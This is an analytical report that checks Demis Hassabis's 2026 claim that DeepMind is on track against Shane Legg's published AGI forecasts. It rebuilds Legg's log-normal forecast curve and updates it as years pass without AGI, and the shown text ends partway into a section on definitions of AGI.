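# Shane Legg's forecast of human-level AI and DeepMind's claim to be on track

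## What Hassabis said in April 2026, and how to check it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with the general cognitive abilities of humans, though people disagree about how much ability that requires. In April 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that he and his colleagues had predicted in 2010, when the company started, that AGI would take about twenty years, and that they were still roughly on schedule. The prediction goes back to the blog of his co-founder Shane Legg, who was predicting when human-level AI would arrive before DeepMind existed.

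The remark comes from 20VC's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026), a podcast interview by Harry Stebbings released on 7 April. Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, because the brain is the only proof anyone has that general intelligence is possible. He said that he had "a probability distribution around the timings" but saw "a very good chance" of AGI within the next five years. Stebbings asked whether that was closer than he had thought, and whether his view had changed over time. "Not really," said Hassabis, and he mentioned the blog posts Legg used to write when DeepMind was starting out and, as Hassabis remembers it, almost nobody was working on AI. The posts are still on the internet for people to check. Hassabis said that "we" used to extrapolate compute (the computing power available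 to train, test and run AI systems) and algorithmic progress, and estimated that AGI would take "around 20 years" from the company's start. He added, "I think we're pretty much on track".

The wording is reliable, since a transcript headed *Demis Hassabis* and a second one from Versolexis match on every phrase that matters here and differ only in small things such as the word order around "20 years". The Decoder's news report on the episode, *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, has the same quotations but merges two statements. It presents the "very good chance" within five years as an assessment that has not changed since 2010, which is not quite what Hassabis said. Five years from the interview is spring 2031 and twenty years from DeepMind's founding is 2030, so the dates are close, but the first statement is a probability (with no number on it) and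 the second is a length of time. Hassabis does not say in the interview how likely he or Legg thought AGI by 2030 was when they started.

### The two men and their company

Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft AI, founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014, according to Gizmodo. Hassabis had come to AI through chess, video games and neuroscience. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, he recalled telling investors that the company would first solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. By "solve intelligence" the founders meant building AGI, so when AGI might arrive directly affected whether the company made sense.

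Legg wrote a doctoral thesis in Switzerland proposing a formal definition of machine intelligence, then spent two years at University College London's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, according to his TEDAI speaker biography, *Shane Legg*. Hassabis called him "Chief Scientist" on the podcast, but Legg's title is Chief AGI Scientist, and he leads the company's technical work on AGI safety. Since September 2026 he has also been Managing Editor of the DeepMind Institute, a new forum for research on how AGI will affect society (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*).

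Hassabis has changed jobs since the interview. Press reports from October 2026 correctly call him DeepMind's chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the change in two messages to staff (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) dates the announcement to 5 August. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, now runs DeepMind. Hassabis told employees that he felt AGI was "close at hand" and wanted time for the big picture. In April, though, he still ran one of the companies competing to build AGI.

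### Why a forecast is not a date

Hassabis met a question about timing with "a probability distribution", and that was the right sort of answer. Suppose a builder is about to extend a house and thinks that the job will most likely take four months. Bad ground or a late delivery could add half a year. No amount of luck will take half a year off a four-month job. The client asks for odds, and the builder gives these:

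| Months until finished | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 15% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 10% |

The mode is the single most likely outcome, which here is four months. The median is the point with even odds on either side. The builder gives a 45% chance of finishing by month four and 65% by month five, so the median is five months. The mean is the average of all the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It is 5.75 months because the small chance of a disaster raises it. A 90% credible interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the outcome, such as three to eight months. These numbers all describe the same opinion, but a client who hears "four months" and a neighbour who hears "nearly six" could easily think the builder had changed his mind.

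The spread also determines what counts as a miss. If the job takes eight months, this builder was only a little unlucky, having given a 20% chance to eight months or more. A builder who said "four months" and meant it to the week would be badly wrong.

Waiting also changes the forecast. Suppose five months pass and the extension still has no roof. That rules out the outcomes of three, four and five months, and scaling the remaining 35% up to 100% gives a mean of almost nine months. The builder's expected finish is now three months later, though he has learned only that the job is not done. This update matters a good deal for anyone who says, sixteen years into a twenty-year forecast, that nothing has changed.

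Legg used a log-normal distribution for his forecast, a lopsided curve in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows the ordinary bell curve. If that bell curve has centre $\mu$ and width $\sigma$, the waiting time has mode $e^{\mu-\sigma^2}$, median $e^{\mu}$ and mean $e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$. The mode is therefore always the earliest of the three and the mean the latest, and the gaps between them grow with $\sigma$. In an invented example (these are not Legg's numbers), the median is 20 years from 2010 and $\sigma$ is 0.5. The mode is then about 16 years, the mean about 23, and the central 90% credible interval runs from roughly 9 years to 45. Someone could accurately report this one forecast as "around 2026" (the mode), "around 2030" (the median) or "around 2033" (the mean).

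The gap also appears in Legg's writing. In the December 2009 blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) explained that his "expected value" (the mean) fell later than his mode because of the probability he gave to the 2030s.

Public statements about AGI seldom specify which of these numbers the speaker means, though readers can sometimes infer it. 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview that Legg gave the *Financial Times* in September, says he still sees a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, which makes 2028 his median. He uses the term for an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do. Hassabis's forecast is harder to interpret. At Stanford he put AGI at 2030 "plus or minus a year" (the automatic transcript prints the year as "20, 30", but he had just said that AGI was only a few years away). That range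 is more informative than a single date, but he didn't say how likely AGI was to arrive within it. The range would be extremely narrow as a 90% credible interval for a technology that nobody has built, but unremarkable if he loosely meant "about 2030".

### What there is to check

Hassabis packed at least five claims into his answer, and they do not stand or fall together.

The easiest claim to check is that Legg published a forecast. He did, in a blog post from December 2009 that survives in an archived copy. Hassabis went from what Legg "used to write" to what "we predicted", but Legg published the post on his own blog before DeepMind existed, while he was a researcher at University College London. The forecast was therefore originally Legg's, and the post can't show how far the company shared his view.

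Hassabis also gave a figure of about twenty years, counted from 2010, which leads to 2030. Legg gave more than one calendar year, so checking the claim partly means finding which of them is about twenty years after 2010. A difference of a few years matters because the forecast is due so soon that it determines whether the most likely year is still ahead or already past.

Hassabis also said they arrived at the date by extrapolating compute and algorithmic progress. This is the most useful part of the claim for anyone checking it early, because those trends can be tested years before 2030. If they fail, the forecast loses its basis, though the date could still turn out to be right.

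The claim that the forecast has not changed rests on the words "Not really", and could mean either that Hassabis kept the same curve or that he kept the same date. He cannot have kept both, because sixteen years without AGI rule out the early part of the curve and push what remains later. If his best guess in 2026 was still about 2030, he must have seen enough progress to offset that delay, and in that sense his view had become more optimistic. He had also had doubts. He told the Stanford audience that in DeepMind's early days, when its program could not win a single point at the video game Pong and the money was running out, he wondered whether the company was ten or even twenty years too early. "Not really" no longer describes either man's position, since both shortened their forecasts in autumn 2026, Hassabis in October and Legg on 25 November.

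All of this assumes that the two men were forecasting the same thing. Legg wrote in 2009 of "roughly human level AGI", while Hassabis requires every cognitive capability of the human mind, which sounds like much more. A forecast can look on time or late depending on which definition the reader uses.

That leaves the claim that events are keeping pace with the forecast, and here the trouble is the phrase "on track".

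### Three meanings of "on track"

"On track" can mean just that the date is still possible. By that standard, the builder is on track at the end of month three even if only a hole has been dug. When Hassabis spoke, 2030 was about four years off, so he was right in this sense, but it would have been hard for him to be wrong. A forecast of AGI by 2020 would have failed this standard, but a forecast that gives some probability to much later dates can keep passing for decades.

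A more careful check of Legg's forecast is to see whether computers became as fast as he expected, and whether the methods and intermediate systems he expected arrived on time. Hassabis gave Stebbings some evidence of this kind. He said AI is ahead of where he thought it would be in most areas, and pointed to video models and to Genie, DeepMind's system for generating interactive worlds. He also listed abilities that were still missing, including learning after training has ended and planning over long periods. But Hassabis was recalling in 2026 what he used to expect, and people tend to remember their forecasts as better than they were. Legg's posts are much better evidence because he wrote down his expectations beforehand. Even if everything in them had happened on time, the plan might have left out a step.

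Most people who hear "on track" probably take it to mean that AGI now looks likely by about 2030. That judgement draws on everything known today, including things that no one had in view in 2010. Hassabis said at Stanford that probably his only scientific surprise of the past fifteen years was how well transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, worked for language. So AGI by 2030 could look likely for reasons that have little to do with the original extrapolation. It's also possible that every trend in the extrapolation holds but AGI arrives late because the last missing piece takes another twenty years.

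The "very good chance" that Hassabis described to Stebbings is a judgement of this last kind, so it cannot be its own evidence. The evidence has to come from other people's forecasts and the state of the technology. Hassabis also gave a reason to be cautious about what the heads of AI companies say in public. He told the students at Stanford that some of his peers were "way too certain" in their pronouncements, and he thought the public might be picking up on ulterior motives such as raising money.

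## What Legg published between 2009 and 2011

Legg used to end each year by reviewing his predictions on his personal blog, and in December 2009 he turned a date that he had been giving for years into a probability distribution. He repeated the forecast in December 2010 and December 2011, and in between he answered an interviewer's question about it. These are his numbers for the arrival of human-level AI:

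| Statement | Mode | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog, December 2009 | about 2025 | | 2028 | 90% between 2018 and 2036 |
| Blog, December 2010 | 2025 | | 2028 | |
| Interview, 2011 | | 2028 | | 80% between 2018 and 2050 |
| Blog, 31 December 2011 | 2025 | | 2028 | |

Every row includes 2028, but it is the mean in the blog posts and the median in the interview. The range in the interview is also far wider, although Legg wrote at the end of that year that his prediction had not changed.

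### The post of December 2009

The forecast comes at the end of *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, after a long discussion of supercomputers and neuroscience. Legg wrote that his prediction "for the last 10 years" had been roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he tried to quantify his beliefs more systematically, he got a mode of about 2025 and an expected value of 2028. His 90% credible interval was 2018 to 2036, which he suggested might be more useful than the other two figures. He did not name the type of curve or say how he had divided the remaining 10% between the years before 2018 and the years after 2036. Legg linked to a graph of the prediction drawn by David McFadzean. The link later broke, but a commenter, Tim Tyler, put a backup online.

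By 8 December 2009, a subscriber to a mailing list on peer-to-peer research had copied the prediction from *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. The copy matches the archived post word for word, so Legg can't have improved his numbers after that date.

He added in brackets that sceptics would deny that human-level AGI had happened when it did. This is a shrewd guess about how people behave, but it is useless as a test, because some people would deny that AGI had arrived whether or not it had. The remark does show that Legg expected an event that informed people could disagree about, not a machine so powerful that nobody could miss it.

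At about the same time, he published *The Teenies*, a list of predictions for the 2010s, which he updated in January 2010. He expected more groups to start AGI projects, particularly from 2015 onwards, and some of them to build small AGIs that would learn to do interesting things but would be "nowhere near human level intelligence". That fits a forecast centred on the second half of the 2020s. However, his forecast interval opens in 2018, which leaves some chance of human-level AGI before 2020, while his unqualified prediction in *The Teenies* leaves none. He gave his best guess in *The Teenies* and his whole distribution in the other post, so anyone who quotes a single line from him has to work out which it reflects.

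In the comments under *The Teenies*, a reader said that Legg's prediction of well-funded AGI projects sounded more like a wish. Legg replied that it mattered more to him whether he and "a few colleagues" could find funding of their own, and that venture capitalists did not seem the right place to start. Hassabis was presumably one of these colleagues, since the two men met in 2009 as researchers at University College London, according to a 2023 profile of Legg in TIME. So Legg already wanted to build something like DeepMind when he published his forecast, and that ambition gave him a reason to believe that human-level AI was near. In his favour, he said that he had held the 2025 date for a decade by then, and he mentioned the search for money only because the reader had needled him.

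### Carl Shulman's objection

In the first comment under the December post, Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about the risks of advanced AI, questioned Legg's interval of 2018 to 2036. He doubted that most people as clever as Legg, with as much knowledge of AI and neuroscience, would bunch their predictions in the same way. If they wouldn't, he wrote, Legg could not be 90% sure of that interval without "a good explanation of why others are coming to different conclusions".

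Shulman's objection was to the narrowness of Legg's distribution, and somebody could share it while agreeing with Legg that the middle was around 2028. When people with similar knowledge disagree widely about a date, most of them must be wrong. A forecaster who can't tell why the others are wrong has to take seriously the chance that he is, usually by spreading his probability over more years.

Legg answered that he didn't know many people who followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about what it could do for AGI design and also thought about trends such as the exponential growth of computer power. The few he had asked had "roughly similar estimates". He admitted there was "quite likely a selection bias" in whom he asked and in who bothers to study all these subjects.

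The admission is honest, but it undermines most of the argument. A neuroscientist who thinks AGI is a century off has little reason to study supercomputer trends, so the people who study all three subjects will mostly be those who already expect AGI fairly soon. Their agreement therefore adds little evidence. Further down the page, for example, Tyler pointed out that his own estimate, from October 2008, agreed with Legg's "to the year". This is weak confirmation, because people who read an AGI researcher's blog probably already expect AGI fairly soon.

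Shulman then named someone from outside the circle, Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Shulman said Tenenbaum had very strong expertise in AI and neuroscience and disagreed "very strongly" with Legg's estimates, especially the 90%, but didn't say what Tenenbaum's own estimate was. "Let's hope that he's right," wrote Legg. Legg was trying to build AGI, but he was worried about the dangers, and in the 2011 interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". In his reply to Shulman, Legg also said that Tenenbaum came at the problem from cognitive science, which Legg thought unlikely to help much with AGI. Shulman asked how much cognitive science he had seen. Legg said he hadn't seen a lot, but people had sent him some example papers, and the work usually seemed to him "shaky and speculative", almost like philosophy.

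Legg dismissed a well-qualified critic by dismissing the critic's field, which Legg admitted he didn't know well. He may still have been right that the solid answers would come from machine learning and neuroscience. But Shulman had asked how Legg could be so sure about when AGI would arrive, and a researcher can back the right approach and still be thirty years out on the date. Legg never answered that part of the objection in the thread. It would stand even if AGI arrived in 2028, because one correct forecast can't show whether he should have been 90% confident or 50%.

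### The same forecast in 2010 and 2011

In his 2010 review, *Goodbye 2010*, Legg called the date of human-level AGI his longest-running prediction. He said it went back to 1999 and had been consistent since, except that he had added a distribution the year before. He now described the distribution as log-normal, with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025.

The interview appeared in 2011 on LessWrong, a discussion site where many of the contributors worried about AI. The interviewer was emailing AI researchers about the risks, and first asked by what years they gave human-level machine intelligence a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. He or she told them to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress, meaning no wars, no disasters and favourable political and economic development. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050, without explanation.

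These answers do not fit the curve he had published. In 2009 he gave a 90% chance to AGI arriving between 2018 and 2036, which left at most 10% for the years after 2036. In the interview he gave a 10% chance to its arriving after 2050, and presumably some further chance to its arriving between 2036 and 2050. Legg had gone from a 90% chance of AGI within an 18-year window to an 80% chance within a 32-year window. The condition makes this change harder to explain, because ruling out wars and disasters removes some of the ways AGI could be late. Shulman had been pushing him in this direction, though nothing in the interview connects the change to Shulman.

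The 50% date doesn't quite fit either, because a log-normal curve with a mean of 2028 reaches 50% slightly earlier. Rounding could easily explain that small difference, but not the fourteen years between 2036 and 2050.

On 31 December 2011 Legg nevertheless wrote that he had decided "once again" to leave his prediction unchanged, as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. This time he attached his own condition, that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war", and added a prediction about a simpler "proto-AGI" within eight years. Evidently he didn't think of his interview answers as a new forecast. He probably had firm views about the middle of the distribution and only rough ones about its tails, which he estimated again whenever somebody asked. That makes the late tail the least reliable part of his forecast, though it determines how long AGI could take before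 he was badly wrong. The 2009 interval puts that point after 2036, whereas under the 2011 answers AGI in 2045 would be late but not shocking.

### 1999 or 2001?

In October 2023, Dwarkesh Patel read Legg's forecast of December 2011 to him on the Dwarkesh Podcast and asked how he had come up with it so early. Legg said that he "first formed those beliefs around 2001", after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for his predictions about technology. That date conflicts with what Legg wrote in 2010, when he dated the prediction to 1999, and with the phrase "last 10 years" in his post of December 2009.

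The book came out in 1999, so he could have read it in either year. The earlier date has better support, because Legg wrote it down about a decade after the event, whereas he gave the later one, "around" 2001, after more than two decades. He may instead have had a date in mind in 1999 and found his reasons for it in 2001, though "first formed" doesn't sound like that. *TIME*'s profile from the same year doesn't settle the matter, because in it Legg says only that he made the prediction more than two decades earlier, while working as a software engineer and after reading Kurzweil.

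A two-year difference doesn't change the forecast, but it does show that the account of its first decade relies on Legg's memory, which is approximate. Some outside evidence supports him. According to TIME, he took the idea of AGI seriously enough to go back to university, and began his doctorate in Switzerland in 2003. That is good evidence that he believed in AGI by then, but not that he already had 2025 in mind.

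In *Interview with Shane Legg*, an undated online interview, Despres asked Legg for his vision of the future. Legg expected a boom in AI around 2020 and said that human-level AI "will be passed in the mid 2020's", though many people wouldn't accept that it had happened. The interview most likely dates from 2008 or 2009, because he mentions his thesis, which he finished in 2008, and "the next decade" in his answer clearly means the 2010s. His forecast has the same date as the December post and the same prediction of stubborn sceptics, but no probabilities. He also told Despres that he expected things to get "really crazy" some time between 2025 and 2040, after the arrival of human-level AGI. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, records that Legg ended a talk in London on 31 October 2009 with a scenario for the early 2020s. So for at least some months before he published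 the distribution, he had been telling people that human-level AI would arrive in the 2020s.

Legg says he took from Kurzweil the belief that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. He concluded that algorithms able to exploit both would become more and more valuable, so people would probably find them, and that during the 2020s it should become possible to train a model on more data than a human takes in during a lifetime. He expected "big things" to start happening then.

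Legg got the trends from Kurzweil's book but did not accept everything in it. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* he mentions Kurzweil once, saying he had always been "a bit sceptical" of the claim that computer power was growing double-exponentially (so that the growth rate itself keeps rising). After compiling his own data on the fastest computers, he saw some evidence for the claim but thought it unlikely to hold for much longer.

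### How the forecast shrank in the retelling

People began to simplify the forecast almost at once. In December 2009 the blogger Al Fin reported in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* that Legg predicted human-level AI "around the year 2025 to 2028". Legg had given those years as the mode and the mean of one distribution, but written as a range they look like the period in which he expected AGI to arrive. Al Fin thought the forecast too optimistic, arguing that human intelligence is not algorithmic, but also reported the 90% interval, which later writers mostly omitted.

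Legg gave 2028 as a mean in 2009 and as a 50% date in 2011, but later accounts attached the 50% chance to earlier years. Hartwich (2026), in *New Zealand ignores the Kiwi who saw the future coming*, wrote in July that Legg had put the odds of AGI by 2028 at 50/50 since 2009 and had "never shifted the date". Hartwich was right that the year itself had not changed for a long time. *TIME* dated the 50% chance even earlier, to Legg's days as a software engineer. By his own 2009 account, Legg had 2025 in mind then and arrived at 2028 only by working out the distribution.

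Other retellings left out the probability. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Legg had joked that if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029, somebody was bound to tell him he was wrong, though he had only ever given it a 50% chance. IBTimes UK quoted the same interview under the headline *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved In 5 Years*.

Counting from 2010, Legg's mode is 15 years away, and his mean and the 50% date from the 2011 interview are both 18 years away. For a podcast, Hassabis's "around 20 years" is a fair approximation of 18 but a poor one of 15. The year Legg thought most likely, 2025, had already ended when Hassabis spoke. Rounding to 20 years moves the date to 2030, later than any of the central figures Legg published, which happens to help the claim that DeepMind is on track.

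Hassabis may have said "we predicted" because he was remembering a separate estimate that the founders made together. Legg also restated the same central dates in 2010 and 2011, when he was chief scientist of the new company, which gives the "we" some support. But Hassabis told his listeners that they could look the posts up, and the dates in those posts are 2025 and 2028.

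## What the published numbers imply for 2026 and after

Legg's 2025 and 2028 are the mode and mean of a single log-normal curve, and together they determine the whole curve. He never published its parameters, so this report calculates them from those two numbers. The resulting curve gives the probability of AGI by any year. It can also be used to work out what someone who still accepted it in 2026 should have believed, given that AGI had not arrived.

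### Rebuilding the curve

Count in years from the start of 2010, a few weeks after Legg's first post. The mode is then 15 and the mean 18. Dividing the formula for the mean by the formula for the mode gets rid of $\mu$:

$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{mode}}=\frac{e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}}{e^{\mu-\sigma^2}}=e^{1.5\sigma^2}$$

The ratio is 18/15, or 1.2, and its natural logarithm is 0.182, so $\sigma^2$ is about 0.12 and $\sigma$ about 0.35. The formula for the mean then gives $\mu=\ln 18-\sigma^2/2\approx 2.83$. The median is $e^{\mu}$, or about 16.9 years, which puts it in December 2026.

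With a $\sigma$ of 0.35, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the wait is within a factor of 1.4 of the median. That range runs from the end of 2021 to the start of 2034.

Legg also published a 90% interval, 2018 to 2036. The calculation didn't use it, so it can serve as a test of the curve, which has 89% of its probability between the start of 2018 and the end of 2036. The curve's own 90% range depends on the method used to choose it. Cutting 5% off each end leaves mid-2019 to early 2040, which ends about four years after Legg's. The shortest range is earlier because the curve is lopsided, and it runs from early 2018 to mid-2037, very close to his. Legg's phrase in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* was "90% credibility region", and he may well have meant the shortest one.

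That is a good match for numbers he rounded to whole years. It suggests he already had something like this curve in 2009, although he didn't call it log-normal until 2010. It also suggests he split the remaining 10% into under 2% before 2018 and about 9% after 2036. The curve puts 27% on the 2030s, the decade he said pulled his mean above his mode.

### The odds Legg gave at the time

Legg's 2009 curve gives a 57% chance of human-level AGI before the start of 2028, so he was somewhat more confident than "50% by 2028" suggests. It gives a 68% chance before the start of 2030, the year Hassabis has named.

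The mode of Legg's forecast is a poor guide to when he expected AGI. He gave it a 36% chance of arriving before the start of 2025 and a 44% chance of arriving before the end of that year. In any log-normal forecast, the event is more likely to happen after the mode than before it.

The philosopher Toby Ord warns about this in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026. His example is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and his median is 2030. Ord writes that most people take a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining", though academics may hope they will hear it as a median. By that standard, people could have started complaining about Legg's forecast in January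 2026, even though he had given human-level AI less than an even chance of arriving by then.

### Updating on sixteen years without AGI

Legg's curve can be updated in the same way as the builder's odds. If $F(t)$ is the original probability of arrival by time $t$, then the probability of arrival between now, $a$, and some later date, $b$, is

$$\frac{F(b)-F(a)}{1-F(a)}$$

On the day of Hassabis's podcast interview in April 2026, $F(a)$ was 0.45. Five years later $F$ will be 0.74. The chance of AGI within those five years was therefore 0.29 divided by 0.55, or 53%. This is compatible with the "very good chance" that Hassabis saw, although some people would use those words only for higher odds.

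The updated median at that point was the end of 2030, so Hassabis could have reached his date by keeping Legg's old curve as years passed without human-level AI. In that case, 2030 was not the original prediction, because the curve's median was 2026 when DeepMind started. If his median really was 2030 from the start, his forecast was later than Legg's, and he needed some encouraging evidence to keep it there. He could say that he was "pretty much on track" in either case.

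His remark at Stanford that AGI would come in 2030 "plus or minus a year" is harder to fit to the curve. When the conversation was published in June 2026, the chance of AGI arriving from 2029 through 2031 was only about 27% on the updated curve. If he meant that AGI would probably arrive in that range, he was much surer of the date than Legg had been.

The table shows how the forecast moves if nothing but the calendar changes. "Before 2028" means before that year begins.

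| Date of the update | Chance before 2028 | Chance before 2029 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2010 | 57% | 63% | December 2026 |
| Start of 2020 | 54% | 60% | mid-2027 |
| October 2023 | 40% | 49% | early 2029 |
| December 2025 | 24% | 35% | second half of 2030 |
| April 2026 | 21% | 32% | end of 2030 |
| December 2026 | 14% | 26% | mid-2031 |

If human-level AI does not arrive, the median of Legg's forecast barely moves in the first ten years, because he put only about 6.5% of his probability there. Over the next seven years, the median moves roughly four years later. By December 2026, half of the original probability is in the past, and a tenth of what remains falls after the start of 2040.

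On this curve, AGI in the near future becomes more likely even as the median date slips. At the start of 2020 the curve gave a 4.5% chance of arrival within the next twelve months, and in December 2026 it gives 13%. Over the same period, the median wait fell from more than seven years to four and a half. It has now almost stopped shortening, since it was about 4.7 years in December 2025. A forecaster who follows the curve would therefore give the same answer, "a bit under five years", in both Decembers.

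### Keeping the date or keeping the curve

Legg has repeated "50% by 2028" for much longer than is consistent with the curve. How much longer depends on whether "by 2028" includes the year 2028. He evidently meant to include it, since he joked to Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* about being told in 2029 that he was wrong. The column for "before 2029" is therefore the fairer comparison.

If "by 2028" includes that year, Legg's 50% estimate in October 2023 nearly matched the updated curve, which gave 49%. If it means before 2028 begins, the curve gave 40%, so he had become somewhat more optimistic. He also told Patel that he wouldn't be surprised if AGI had not arrived by then, because research often runs into unexpected problems.

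By December 2025 Legg's forecast no longer fit the curve on either reading. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he gave the same 50% in an interview with Hannah Fry, but the curve had dropped to 35%, or 24% on the stricter reading. He had not lowered his number after two more years without AGI, so he must have become more hopeful about the years that were left.

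A probability of 35% is odds of about 0.54 to 1, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. To move from one to the other, Legg needed evidence nearly twice as likely if AGI arrives by the end of 2028 as if it doesn't. That is a modest requirement for two years in which AI improved quickly. By late November 2026, when he raised his figure to 65%, the curve had dropped to 26%, so the same calculation requires evidence more than five times as likely in the first case, or about eleven times with the stricter reading of the date.

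Legg may have had such evidence. The update in the table leaves out what AI systems can do, which anyone who works on them would consider. But 65% is a new forecast, and if it proves accurate, most of the credit should go to what he learned after 2009.

A forecaster who repeats the same date and probability as the date approaches is raising his estimate of the chance per remaining year. Legg's "50% by the end of 2028" spread that chance over nineteen years in January 2010, but over only a little more than two in December 2026. If he had not changed his mind, his median would have moved slightly later every year, so writers who admire him for never moving his date are mistaking a change in his forecast for consistency.

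Later in 2026, Hassabis revised his forecast to AGI in two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). Legg's curve, updated to the second half of that year, gives a probability of about 25% within two years and a little over a third within three. The old curve was enough to support Hassabis's April statement, but justifying the later one would take a good deal of new evidence.

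### The same exercise with the 2011 answers

Legg's answers to the LessWrong interviewer, 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, give a different curve. Those dates are 8, 18 and 40 years after 2010. On a log-normal curve, the ratio of the median to the 10% point equals the ratio of the 90% point to the median. Here the ratios are 2.25 and 2.22, so a log-normal curve with a median of 18 years and a $\sigma$ of about 0.63 fits his answers to within a few months.

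The interview curve has its mode in 2022 and its mean at the end of 2031. Its central 80% spans 32 years, about twice as long as that of the blog curve, which runs from late 2020 to mid-2036, less than sixteen years.

Updating both curves to December 2026 gives these results:

| | Blog (mode 2025, mean 2028) | Interview (10/50/90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance before 2028 | 14% | 7% |
| Chance before 2029 | 26% | 14% |
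| Chance before 2030 | 37% | 20% |
| Median | mid-2031 | mid-2036 |
| Date with a 10% chance of a later arrival | early 2040 | 2059 |

By October 2023, Legg was already more optimistic than his interview forecast, which at that point gave only a 30% chance of AGI before 2029. Hassabis's April statement also looks bolder against that forecast, because the chance of AGI within five years is 30% instead of 53%. Whether DeepMind is "on track" therefore depends heavily on which of Legg's two forecasts a reader starts from, although both have 2028 near the middle. The blog forecast is more likely to be his considered view, since he published it three times, but the interview forecast has a more believable tail for an invention that nobody knew how to make.

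### How far to trust the reconstruction

Two rounded numbers determine the blog curve, a mode of "about 2025" and a mean of 2028, and the late tail is sensitive to the rounding. If the mean stays at 2028, moving the mode half a year later would put the date when 5% of the probability remains in late 2038, while moving it half a year earlier would put that date in the spring of 2041. The curve's shape is also an assumption, though Legg stated it himself.

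The year labels are ambiguous in the same way. The calculation uses the start of 2028. If Legg meant the end of both years, the original median moves from December 2026 to December 2027, but the updated figures hardly change, with a 13% chance before 2028 and a median in late 2031. Starting the count in 2012, to match his post of 31 December 2011, makes even less difference, giving a 15% chance and a median in early 2031.

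A log-normal curve also assumes that AGI will arrive eventually, because its probabilities add up to 100%. Contributors to a 2011 LessWrong discussion, *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, worked out what happens without that assumption. One started with a 90% chance that AI would ever be created, spread evenly over the years 2000 to 2100. Eleven years without AI barely lowered that chance, and it would still be above 80% if AI had not arrived by 2050. When the contributor instead used a bell curve centred on 2050, with a standard deviation of ten years, the chance fell to 17% if AI had not arrived by 2070. The narrower the range of dates people forecast, the faster their confidence that AI will ever arrive should fall once those dates pass without it.

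If a 90% chance that AGI ever arrives is applied to Legg's blog curve, that chance falls to 82% by December 2026, and the chance of arrival before 2028 drops from 14% to 11%. The chance of arrival within the next year still rises, from about 4% at the start of 2020 to 11% now. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) calls this pattern counterintuitive. As a search goes on without success, the next attempt becomes more likely to succeed, while the search as a whole becomes less likely to. If AGI has not arrived by 2040, the blog curve would leave a 31% chance that it ever will, and the wider interview curve 65%.

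Every updated figure here applies only if AGI had not arrived by the date of the update. Some people think it already has, so they can only score the forecast against the date they think it arrived.

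## Which event the forecast is about

Judging whether AGI arrived on time requires a definition of AGI, and Legg barely gave one in December 2009. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* he forecast "roughly human level AGI" without saying which humans he meant, which tasks the system would have to do or who would judge the result. He and Hassabis have since attached fuller definitions to their dates, but those definitions differ.

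The term AGI was quite new, and Legg had helped to introduce it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Legg came up with it independently in 2001, when the AI researcher Ben Goertzel needed a title for a book. The book's definition covers systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve a variety of complex problems and learn to solve new ones. It does not mention humans. Peter Voss, who popularised the term with Legg and Goertzel, remembers a stricter meaning. He told Fortune (2025) that they meant AI that could learn any cognitive task a competent person can do and perform it "reliably".

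Legg remembers it differently again. He says he proposed AGI as the name of a field of study, but then people online started asking when "AGI" would arrive, and the term came to mean a kind of machine. He now thinks it was perhaps a mistake not to define it.

### A measure of intelligence with no human mark on it

Legg did have an exact definition of intelligence when he made his forecast. He had worked it out with Marcus Hutter, his doctoral supervisor. For *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) they gathered about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and boiled them down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned that phrase into mathematics in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007):

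$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

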